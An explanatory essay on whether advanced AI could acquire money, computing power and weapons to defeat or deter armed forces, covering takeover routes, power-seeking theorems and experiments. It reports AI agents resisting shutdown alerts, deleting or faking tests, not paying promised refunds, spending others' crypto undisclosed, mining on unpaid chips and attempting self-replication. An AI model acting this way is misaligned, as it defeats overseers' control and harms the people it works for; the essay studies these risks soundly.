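# Could Advanced AI Gain the Resources to Defeat Human Armed Forces, and How Could That Be Tested?

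## What does it mean to ask whether an AI could defeat armed forces?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control from human governments against their will. In many accounts of how it might happen, armed forces either lose to the AI systems or fail to act against them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have debated this step for more than a decade, and people with military experience have recently joined the debate. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "could" and "defeat" can each mean several different things.

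This question concerns successors to today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools such as a browser, a command line or other software and give it a task to pursue over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, adds that agents work with little or no human oversight. Training and running models takes computing power, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. With more computing power, an agent can run more copies of itself or run each copy for longer, which is why discussions of what an AI might try to acquire include computing power as well as money and weapons.

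A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a mundane example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one anyone had in mind. Misalignment does not require a conscious or hostile machine, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this holds for catastrophic cases too.

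Hard power is the ability to compel others by physical force or the threat of it. An AI agent that breaks into computer networks can do great damage without having hard power. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far an AI with that ability would be from gaining hard power.

Loss of control, a broader term than takeover, refers to a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. A rogue deployment, in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission, might be an early stage of loss of control, or it might end within hours when an engineer notices it. Pistillo (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, finds that loss of control is addressed in California's Senate Bill 53, in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the European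 Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known term in this debate is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Earlier writers on superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, had assumed something similar without defining it. Bostrom had already defined a related concept, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A decisive strategic advantage could be used to create a singleton.

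In *Superintelligence 7*, an online seminar led by KatjaGrace (2014), readers applied the definition to historical cases to judge how large a lead would be needed. One proposed the Manhattan Project, reasoning that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted that this would have been enough, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do. The other popular example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Sceptics pointed to epidemic disease and the many local people who fought on the Spanish side. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who became the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have human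 helpers too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions.

The seminar also discussed an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was too high, since a project need only outmatch the part of the world that could stop it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. That objection seems right as far as the definition goes, because domination requires superiority over whoever would resist, and total output is only a rough proxy for that.

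Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the era. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that wrecked human civilisation and itself in the same attack would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, even though the attack would be catastrophic. An AI could also beat one country's army and still fall far short of the definition if other countries remained able to strike back.

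The holder does not have to be an AI, either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, one of which, the "dominance doctrine", applies the concept to states. It holds that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise every opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk to itself. It assumes that the country's operators keep the AI under their control. The "extinction doctrine" largely agrees about how powerful the AI would be but rejects that assumption.

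### Could it, would it, and would it have the means?

People often treat three separate questions as one. Bengio and colleagues distinguish them as conditions for any severe loss of control: AI systems must be able to do enough (capability), they must tend to use their abilities harmfully (propensity), and people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm. Specialists call the third condition affordance, meaning what a system's surroundings give it the means to do.

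An AI might be able to plan a campaign better than any general staff but have no tendency to act against the people it works for. Another might have both the ability and the tendency but be able to act only through a chat window. A less capable system with a dangerous tendency could be connected to many weapons because a ministry was in a hurry. Bengio and colleagues divide deployment further into how critical the systems around the AI are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators authorise it to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities for autonomous replication (copying itself to new computers and keeping the copies running without human help) that a customer service chatbot lacks.

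If all three conditions are necessary, the chance of a takeover is a product:

P(takeover) ≤ P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(affordance, given both)

If each factor is one half, the probability is at most one in eight. Sceptics rely on this arithmetic, which is sound as long as each factor is estimated conditional on the earlier ones, because the factors can be far from independent. A sufficiently capable system might obtain access that nobody gave it, so the third factor would rise with the first. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give a reason to seek the same means, would also tie the second factor to the first. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in every case, because the relevant factors differ from one pathway to another. They also observe that evidence for one step in a pathway does not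 automatically support the rest. This limits the arguments of both sides, since a spectacular cyberattack does not establish that an army would lose, nor a secure armoury that an AI would never try.

The three questions call for different kinds of evidence. Testers can measure capability if they do enough elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Developers then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they commit to strengthening safeguards or holding the model back. Propensity is harder to establish, partly because models can now often recognise a test. Affordances are mostly facts about institutions, such as who can fire which weapons, over which network, and with whose signature. A former officer may well know more about these than a machine learning researcher. According to CSET, a policy research centre at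 Georgetown University, the EU Code requires providers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

### Whose aims, and how fast?

People, as well as a misaligned AI, could turn an AI-run force against a government. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, considers a future in which autonomous systems have replaced most of the humans in a chain of command, and concludes that an outside hack, an insider staging a coup or a misaligned system could each turn a decisive share of the force against the government. The physical result might be much the same in all three cases, but the question of propensity differs. When a person directs the seizure, the AI needs no aims of its own and may be working exactly as its user intends, so better alignment with the user would make matters worse.

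Commentators weigh the two dangers differently. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 podcast interview, Kokotajlo lists loss of control and concentration of power as separate risks. He discusses robot armies commanded by superintelligence, which come to hold "the real hard power", under concentration of power. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Franzen was responding in part to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and had personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

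Hubinger's figure, sometimes the first number a newcomer hears, is not an estimate of the chance that an AI would defeat an army. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints, each with its own burden of proof. Military defeat is not one of these endpoints, but it could be a step towards any of them, and humanity might also reach one without it.

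In some of the scenarios that Amadori and colleagues collect, a single AI system cooperates for a time and then suddenly takes over. In others, people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI widely and come to over-rely on it for decisions and other important social functions. An army could then remain intact and well equipped, without having lost a battle, while AI systems make the decisions that matter.

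*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The paper also reviews three mechanisms of disempowerment proposed by the philosopher Adam Bales: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. A contest with armed forces fits best under domination.

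The slow version can also lead to the sudden one. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has described a sequence in which an AI company hands more and more work to its AI agents until they control the company. By then, governments and militaries depend so fully on the company's systems that the agents could seize hard power.

### Three routes, and three meanings of "defeat"

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, offers a convenient map of how an AI might come by hard power. Steckler is a former US Army company commander and does not believe the scenarios, but the map does not depend on that. It has three routes, which an AI could combine:

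- It takes control of an existing arsenal. In the most common version, the weapons are drones and other AI-enabled systems that a military has built and handed over to AI control.
- It builds an arsenal of its own, in autonomous factories that it constructs or takes over, or by persuading enough people to do the manufacturing.
- It gets armed forces not to fight, through threats, extortion or persuasion aimed at political and military leaders, or by controlling some asset so powerful that resistance looks too dangerous.

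Each route depends mainly on a different condition. The first depends heavily on affordances, especially how much of its force a military connects to AI and how many people remain between the AI and that force. The second requires the most AI capability and industrial capacity, and it takes time, during which others may notice. The third requires the least hardware but depends most on what people do, since leaders must give the order to stand down and their subordinates must obey it.

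The routes also lead to different kinds of defeat. Destroying armed forces means eliminating so many of their people and weapons that they cannot go on fighting. For a large country with forces spread over many bases, this is an enormous physical task, however intelligent the attacker. Disabling them is less demanding in one respect, since troops and equipment may survive intact as long as they cannot act effectively. But disabled forces recover, so an AI that relied on this would have to keep them out of action until it no longer needed to. A test of whether it could paralyse an army for a day would provide little evidence about whether it could do so for a year.

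Deterrence requires the least physical capability. Steckler's precondition is that an AI be capable of "defeating or deterring" militaries, and deterring them takes much less than defeating them. A deterrent works if leaders believe that fighting would be worse than giving way, and a small state with a few nuclear weapons can sometimes convince a great power of this. Deterrence also achieves less. Nuclear-armed states have deterred one another for decades, and none has dominated the world as a result. An AI that could make governments leave it alone would have serious hard power but might still be far from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

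Steckler says the belief that AI will eventually take over by military force is widespread in the AI safety community, and names Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman among those who have set out versions of it. Steckler thinks AI agents already pose grave dangers but considers a takeover by force improbable, because too many unlikely events would have to coincide. Bengio and colleagues find that experts are similarly divided over loss of control in general. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

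## Why would an AI seek resources, and why would it become good at getting them?

In most accounts of AI takeover, the AI's ultimate goal is something other than conquest, perhaps something mundane, but money, computing power or freedom from interference would help achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented an early version of this argument for instrumental convergence in 2008.

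### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot that only plays chess. He assumed that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, and argued that the consequences depend little on the goal or the type of software.

A capable robot could change its own code. A better algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has a reason to look for one. But a careless change might alter its goal, and later versions would then play less chess or none, so the robot also has a reason to state its goal explicitly and guard it against tampering. Inconsistent preferences also cause waste, since someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that improves itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to act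 like the rational agent of economics, which maximises the expected value of a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome). The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. And whatever its goal, a system can almost always achieve more with more space, time, energy and matter.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines these drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Much of the later dispute is about how hard it would be to counteract them, which the definition leaves open.

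In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the argument and paired it with the orthogonality thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If so, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will have benign goals, but some of its behaviour may still be predictable because of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's categories of convergent means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

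Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took the thesis as a reason to expect existential catastrophe by default. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this conclusion requires two more premises. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before deployment, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman AI that values power as a means would pose a catastrophic danger to humanity.

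### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and each state pays a reward. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is then roughly the value an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

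POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best value attainable from s, and E_R is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

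The central proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is the best final state under a reward function, then swapping its reward with that of another state in which the agent could remain makes staying on better. Each reward function under which shutdown is best therefore has a partner under which survival is better, so survival is at least as good as shutdown for at least half of the ways of reassigning the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this bound to three-quarters for a toy environment with four states in which the agent could remain, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, which has far more such states, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

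These results need strong assumptions. The policy must be optimal, the environment must be finite and fully observable, and the larger set of options must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They proved theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

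Seeking power is not optimal by definition. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues built, the agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the less powerful state is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

### When more options stop being better

A simpler result bears more directly on resources. Sienicki and Sienicki compare two sets of policies open to an agent, Π₁ and Π₂, where Π₂ contains everything in Π₁ and possibly more. If V(π) is the expected value of following policy π, then

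sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where "sup" is, loosely, the best value the agent can attain. An agent that receives extra options for nothing can always ignore them and do what it would have done anyway, so its best result cannot get worse. A chess robot with a second computer can leave it in the box. The result may not get better either, since the new options could be useless for the goal, and the inequality gives no assurance that a trained system would use them well.

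It holds only if the goal and the environment stay the same and the old options keep their value. Acquiring something usually breaks that condition, because it takes time, changes the environment or provokes a response. Suppose the robot's best plan is worth 10 and would be worth 12 with a second computer. A free computer is worth having. But if the robot has to steal it, and has a 30% chance of losing everything because the owners catch it and switch it off, the theft is worth 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, which is less than the 10 it would get without stealing.

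The response is also likely to be strongest for the resources that matter most here. A government would certainly notice the loss of a missile battery, while a company might miss a small loss of cloud computing. So even if an AI has a reason to collect some resources, we can't conclude much about whether it would seek weapons until someone has estimated the difficulty and risk of taking them.

### Critics of the thesis

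Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often travel together:

- Power would help to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that the first is easy to support, but the argument for catastrophe needs the last. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might show similar restraint.

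Thorstad thinks the theorems do not close this gap. One objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland, which makes the shutdown problem absurdly easy to solve. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that these states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument depended on that inference.

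Thorstad also doubts that an AI could easily have ended up with the swapped reward functions as its goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street did not come close to preferring to harm her just because many crimes were possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a similar point. Most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, but that is a poor reason to expect the next car off the production line to fail. Training selects among goals, and how well it does so has to be determined empirically rather than by counting the possible goals.

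Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also reaches a sceptical result, but by a different argument. Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality produces only certain biases, including biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. One reply is that Gallow's models include nothing like gathering resources now for later use, which is what the thesis is about. *The Veto Variable* replies that its own argument treats possible human override as a disadvantage to the agent and does not depend on any distribution of random goals. It concedes, though, that an argument that gives the direction of an effect but not its size can show that an incentive exists but cannot support a prediction.

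Tarsney takes a middle position that seems about right. Tarsney models agents making choices in decision trees, and concludes that power is a convergent goal but that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, it is not obvious whether a laboratory or a shipping fleet gives its owner more power. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. It is therefore more informative about AI that could defeat an army than about the much weaker systems researchers can study now.

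### When would it be rational to try?

Carlsmith proposes a framework for when an AI with an incentive to seek power would choose to do so. The AI must first be able to make plans and carry them out, understand the world well enough to recognise a route to power, and care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs a month.

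For an AI that meets these conditions, the choice depends on how much it values success, how likely success is, and how good the best cooperative alternative would be. How bad failure would be also counts, as does any inhibition about the steps along the way. Leaving inhibitions aside, an attempt is rational when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

where p is the chance of success, S the value of success, F the value of failure and C the value of cooperating.

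Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60. The AI does better to make an attempt than to cooperate only if its chance of success is above 60%. At 50%, for example, the attempt is worth 50, which is less than cooperation, while at 70% it is worth 70, which is more.

Each of these changes alone would raise the chance of success the AI needs above 60%. If people offer the AI a cooperative arrangement worth 90, it needs a 90% chance. If failure is worth −100, because its developers would replace it with a system that worked against its goals, it needs 80%. If an inhibition takes 10 off the value of any attempt, successful or not, it needs 70%. If the AI has modest aims, so that ruling the world is worth only 65 to it, it needs about 92%.

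Carlsmith uses the framework to examine older arguments, including Bostrom's. They tend to assume an AI so capable that it could take over very easily, with near certainty and by many different routes. The risk of failure would hardly deter such an AI, and even a trivial gain would be enough reason to take over. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it succeeded. Inhibitions would also do less to prevent a takeover, because an AI that will not lie might have another route that involves no lying. If the AI has a lower chance of success and fewer routes, the details of what it values begin to matter, and imperfect training might be enough to keep it cooperative.

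In this framework, armed forces might defeat an AI that attacked, and they can also deter an attack by lowering p enough to make it irrational. Deterrence only works on an AI that estimates its chances reasonably well.

### Independence instead of confrontation

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that an AI might prefer to build its own industrial base away from Earth rather than confront humans or obey them permanently. The paper starts from a model by the researcher Denis Saklakov, in which an AI under human control risks being shut down at every step. The AI can remove that risk by confronting humans, but it takes a one-time loss by doing so. If confrontation would still leave the AI better off, rational humans anticipate this and try to shut it down first, which makes conflict more likely. Otherwise, peace can be stable.

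A patient AI has much more to gain from confrontation than an impatient one. Suppose an AI earns one unit per step, discounts each later step by 1% and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step. Continued compliance is worth about 50 units to it, and operating with no risk of shutdown is worth 100, so it gains from confrontation if it loses less than about 50 units in the process. If it discounts each later step by 10% instead, the two values are about 9 and 10, and it gains only if it loses less than one unit.

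Potapov objects that this leaves out a third possibility. An AI could cooperate while it still needs Earth's factories, energy and precision parts, and invest in machinery elsewhere that gradually makes it less dependent on them. Machines do not need air or mild temperatures. On Mars, Potapov's example, carbon dioxide, water ice and rock could supply most of the bulk materials for industry. Even with much better robots, the project would take decades to a century. Early on, a fight would cut the AI off from supplies it could not replace. As it became less dependent, the people who might shut it down would have less power over it, and it would have less reason to fight them.

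The argument does not depend on the AI being benevolent, which is a strength, but it is qualitative, and Potapov leaves the formal version to others. One difficulty is that an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it within a year cannot wait decades for a Martian foundry. Another, which Potapov acknowledges, is trust. Humans may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep cooperating, and the AI may be unable to show that it will not exploit its position. A government watching an AI build an independent industrial base might reasonably suspect that the AI was also building the means to win a war. Potapov's third possibility makes confrontation less inevitable than it is in some models, but it does so by letting the AI become harder to control.

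### Skills that serve any end

An AI with a reason to seek resources would also need the ability to get them. Developers could produce that ability without training for it directly, because customers pay for planning, programming, persuasion and research, which are also useful for gaining resources. Tarsney notes that AI systems able to carry out complex plans could substitute for human labour and so have enormous economic value. Buyers would also want an AI that meets most of Carlsmith's conditions, since a good assistant has to plan, follow through, know how the world works and care about later outcomes, such as whether a product launch happens next spring.

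An AI can also use these skills for its own purposes. If it can negotiate with suppliers for a manufacturer, it can negotiate for itself, and if it can find money for a research project, it can use some of the same knowledge to find money for itself. Training can discourage a system from misusing what it knows, but removing the knowledge would also make it unfit for the work. An AI that is good at AI research can also help to improve its successors, which is the effect Omohundro described in the chess robot.

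Some abilities that matter in war, such as coordinating large forces under fire, are less like office work, and it is less clear that commercial training would teach them. But states are paying directly for military uses of AI, which may close that gap.

### The SysAdmin experiment

Researchers can test whether existing models take more than a task requires. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models administered a Linux computer inside a sealed-off test environment. Each run was a single conversation containing ten ordinary tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a script, with up to 25 turns per task. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and the results of automatic tests of its work, and it had to write down its reasoning with each command.

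Azarm and colleagues ran every model ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In one condition, they added no pressure. In another, they warned the model in its instructions that it would be terminated if it ended with a pass rate below 70%. In a third, they told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and in the fourth, they included both messages.

The study defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. It divided this behavior into self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, modifying the environment and strategic concealment. In one task, for example, the model has to set up secure remote access to a server. Adding its own key so that it could get back in later would count as power-seeking, although this takes no more skill than the task itself. Failing a task did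 not count, and neither did using extra privileges that the task needed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models in the test, judged all the records, including its own, and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks (1.82%). Human annotators agreed with 40 of the 51 flags. The table gives the power-seeking rates corrected for the judge's errors. It also gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for two other kinds of misbehaviour that Azarm and colleagues measured separately.

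| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Gaming the tests | Resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0 |

The rates are low, and the highest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, probably overstates the problem. That model often went on to tasks that nobody had assigned yet, guessing the instructions from the tasks' names, which Azarm and colleagues regard as closer to hallucination than to strategy. To test the judge, they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This suggests that the judge can recognise blatant cases, but it is weaker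 evidence that it would recognise subtle ones.

The threat of termination did not raise power-seeking overall. Before correction, the rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with no added pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get above 70%. Task difficulty made a larger difference. The rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer.

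The power-seeking rates in the table's first column leave out a more striking behaviour. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with a valid code, telling it to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts. This looks like resistance to shutdown, which the study's own definition of power-seeking includes. There is an innocent explanation, at least for Claude, which treated the alert as an attempt at manipulation after it arrived as a user's message and not through the more trusted channel for system instructions. Such suspicion is useful against intruders but dangerous when the alert is genuine. The experiment cannot cleanly separate this suspicion from resistance to shutdown, but a commander who needed to stop an AI system would care about the refusal whatever the reason for it.

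Some models also cheated. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after having trouble configuring a server, and GPT-5 mini built a fake program that gave the answers the tests expected. These cases weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Language models do understand instructions better than the simple agents in early examples of misdirected goals, but a model that answers well in conversation may still behave badly fifteen turns into a difficult task. The cheating is still very far from disempowering humanity, so it does not refute Thorstad's larger point.

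*SysAdmin* measured only what models tended to do, so it does not show that they lack the ability to gain power. Azarm and colleagues list further limits. The sample is too small to detect small effects, and the correction assumes that human annotators, who checked only a sample of the 2,749 benign verdicts, would have agreed with all of them. A single model did the judging, and it was instructed not to flag unneeded privileges where using them was standard practice. Every run used the same ten Linux tasks in the same order. All seven models tested are also older than the frontier models of late 2026.

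*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a separate experiment, tested whether agents would break a rule when doing so helped with a task. Violations were again rare. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful or indispensable increased violations more than raising the stakes or mentioning the model's survival did. The experiment found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. This pattern fits Carlsmith's framework better than a general desire for power, since the agents broke rules mainly when doing so helped with the task.

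Neither experiment gave an agent much time. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that ten short tasks may be too few for instrumental convergence to appear. They propose tests that last days or weeks, in which small gains in control over the environment could build on one another.

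## What resources have AI agents managed to obtain so far?

In the *SysAdmin* experiment, agents worked on sealed-off computers that held little worth taking. Elsewhere, agents have dealt with real customers, networks and people, either by arrangement or by mistake. Researchers have measured agents' ability to earn money fairly carefully, but most of what outsiders know about unauthorised access comes from incidents that companies disclosed, often months later.

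### Money

The broadest evidence on agents' ability to earn money comes from the Remote Labor Index, introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name by Mazeika and colleagues. It consists of 240 freelance projects that human professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken about 11 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3% when running at high effort. It also reported scores of about 21% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

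Clients had paid about $144,000 for all 240 projects. If the projects Fable 5.2 completed were of average value, it did roughly $59,000 worth of work. That is not an estimate of what it could earn, because the index leaves out much of what freelancers do to get paid. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with the client during the project, such as tutoring, and no agent had to win a job, agree a price or chase an invoice. An agent that fell short on 59% of its jobs would soon have refunds to pay and a bad reputation. Prices would also fall if thousands of copies offered the same service, since the $144,000 reflects what people charged without that competition.

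On the other hand, an agent can take many jobs at once, work through the night and pick the kinds of project it does well. Its income could therefore be higher or lower than the score suggests. The score does show that an agent can produce work people pay for in many fields. In ordinary use, though, the money goes to whoever runs the agent, and the index does not test whether an agent could get funds that its operator does not control.

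Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can run a business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs employees did the physical work for an hourly fee. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that would have cost it $15.

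Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer Claude models with better software were mostly making a profit when running shops. That same month, Wall Street Journal reporters described how they had persuaded the agent in their own trial to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. It lost more than $1,000. The customers in these trials were mostly having fun, and an agent with a lot of money would attract people with stronger motives to manipulate it.

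Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in early 2026. The model, which Andon Labs had told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised customers refunds and didn't pay them. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 held in autumn 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for about two weeks. Two made money and four lost it, which could be luck over such a short period. All these trials used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so they are a better guide to how agents in business go wrong than to how much a current one would earn.

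There is much less evidence of agents taking money without permission. Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that an OpenAI model with no funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Programmers use test cryptocurrency to try out software, and it normally has no market value. The case is evidence of the model's willingness to use someone else's property without disclosing it, but the model gained almost nothing.

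### Computing power

An agent that wanted to run more copies of itself would need chips. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how ROME began mining cryptocurrency on Alibaba's chips while researchers at the company were training it. Nobody had asked it to, and the researchers learned of it through security alerts. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent used an environment hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for a wider attack, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*. Both agents used computing capacity that someone else was paying for. An agent can do this for a while, but the owner can take the capacity back after noticing.

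Autonomous replication is harder than using someone else's chips for a while. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, divided this problem into parts in RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas:

- obtaining money and computing power;
- getting a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
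- installing the copy on a new computer;
- keeping it running there.

AISI tested these abilities separately, so a high score does not mean a model copied itself from start to finish. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and above 50% on the hardest version of nine. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

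The scoring was generous in one respect. Each model had ten attempts at a task, and AISI counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Giving a model ten attempts is a reasonable way to find out what it can do at its best. Outside a test, though, a failed attempt might alert someone, who would then prevent another.

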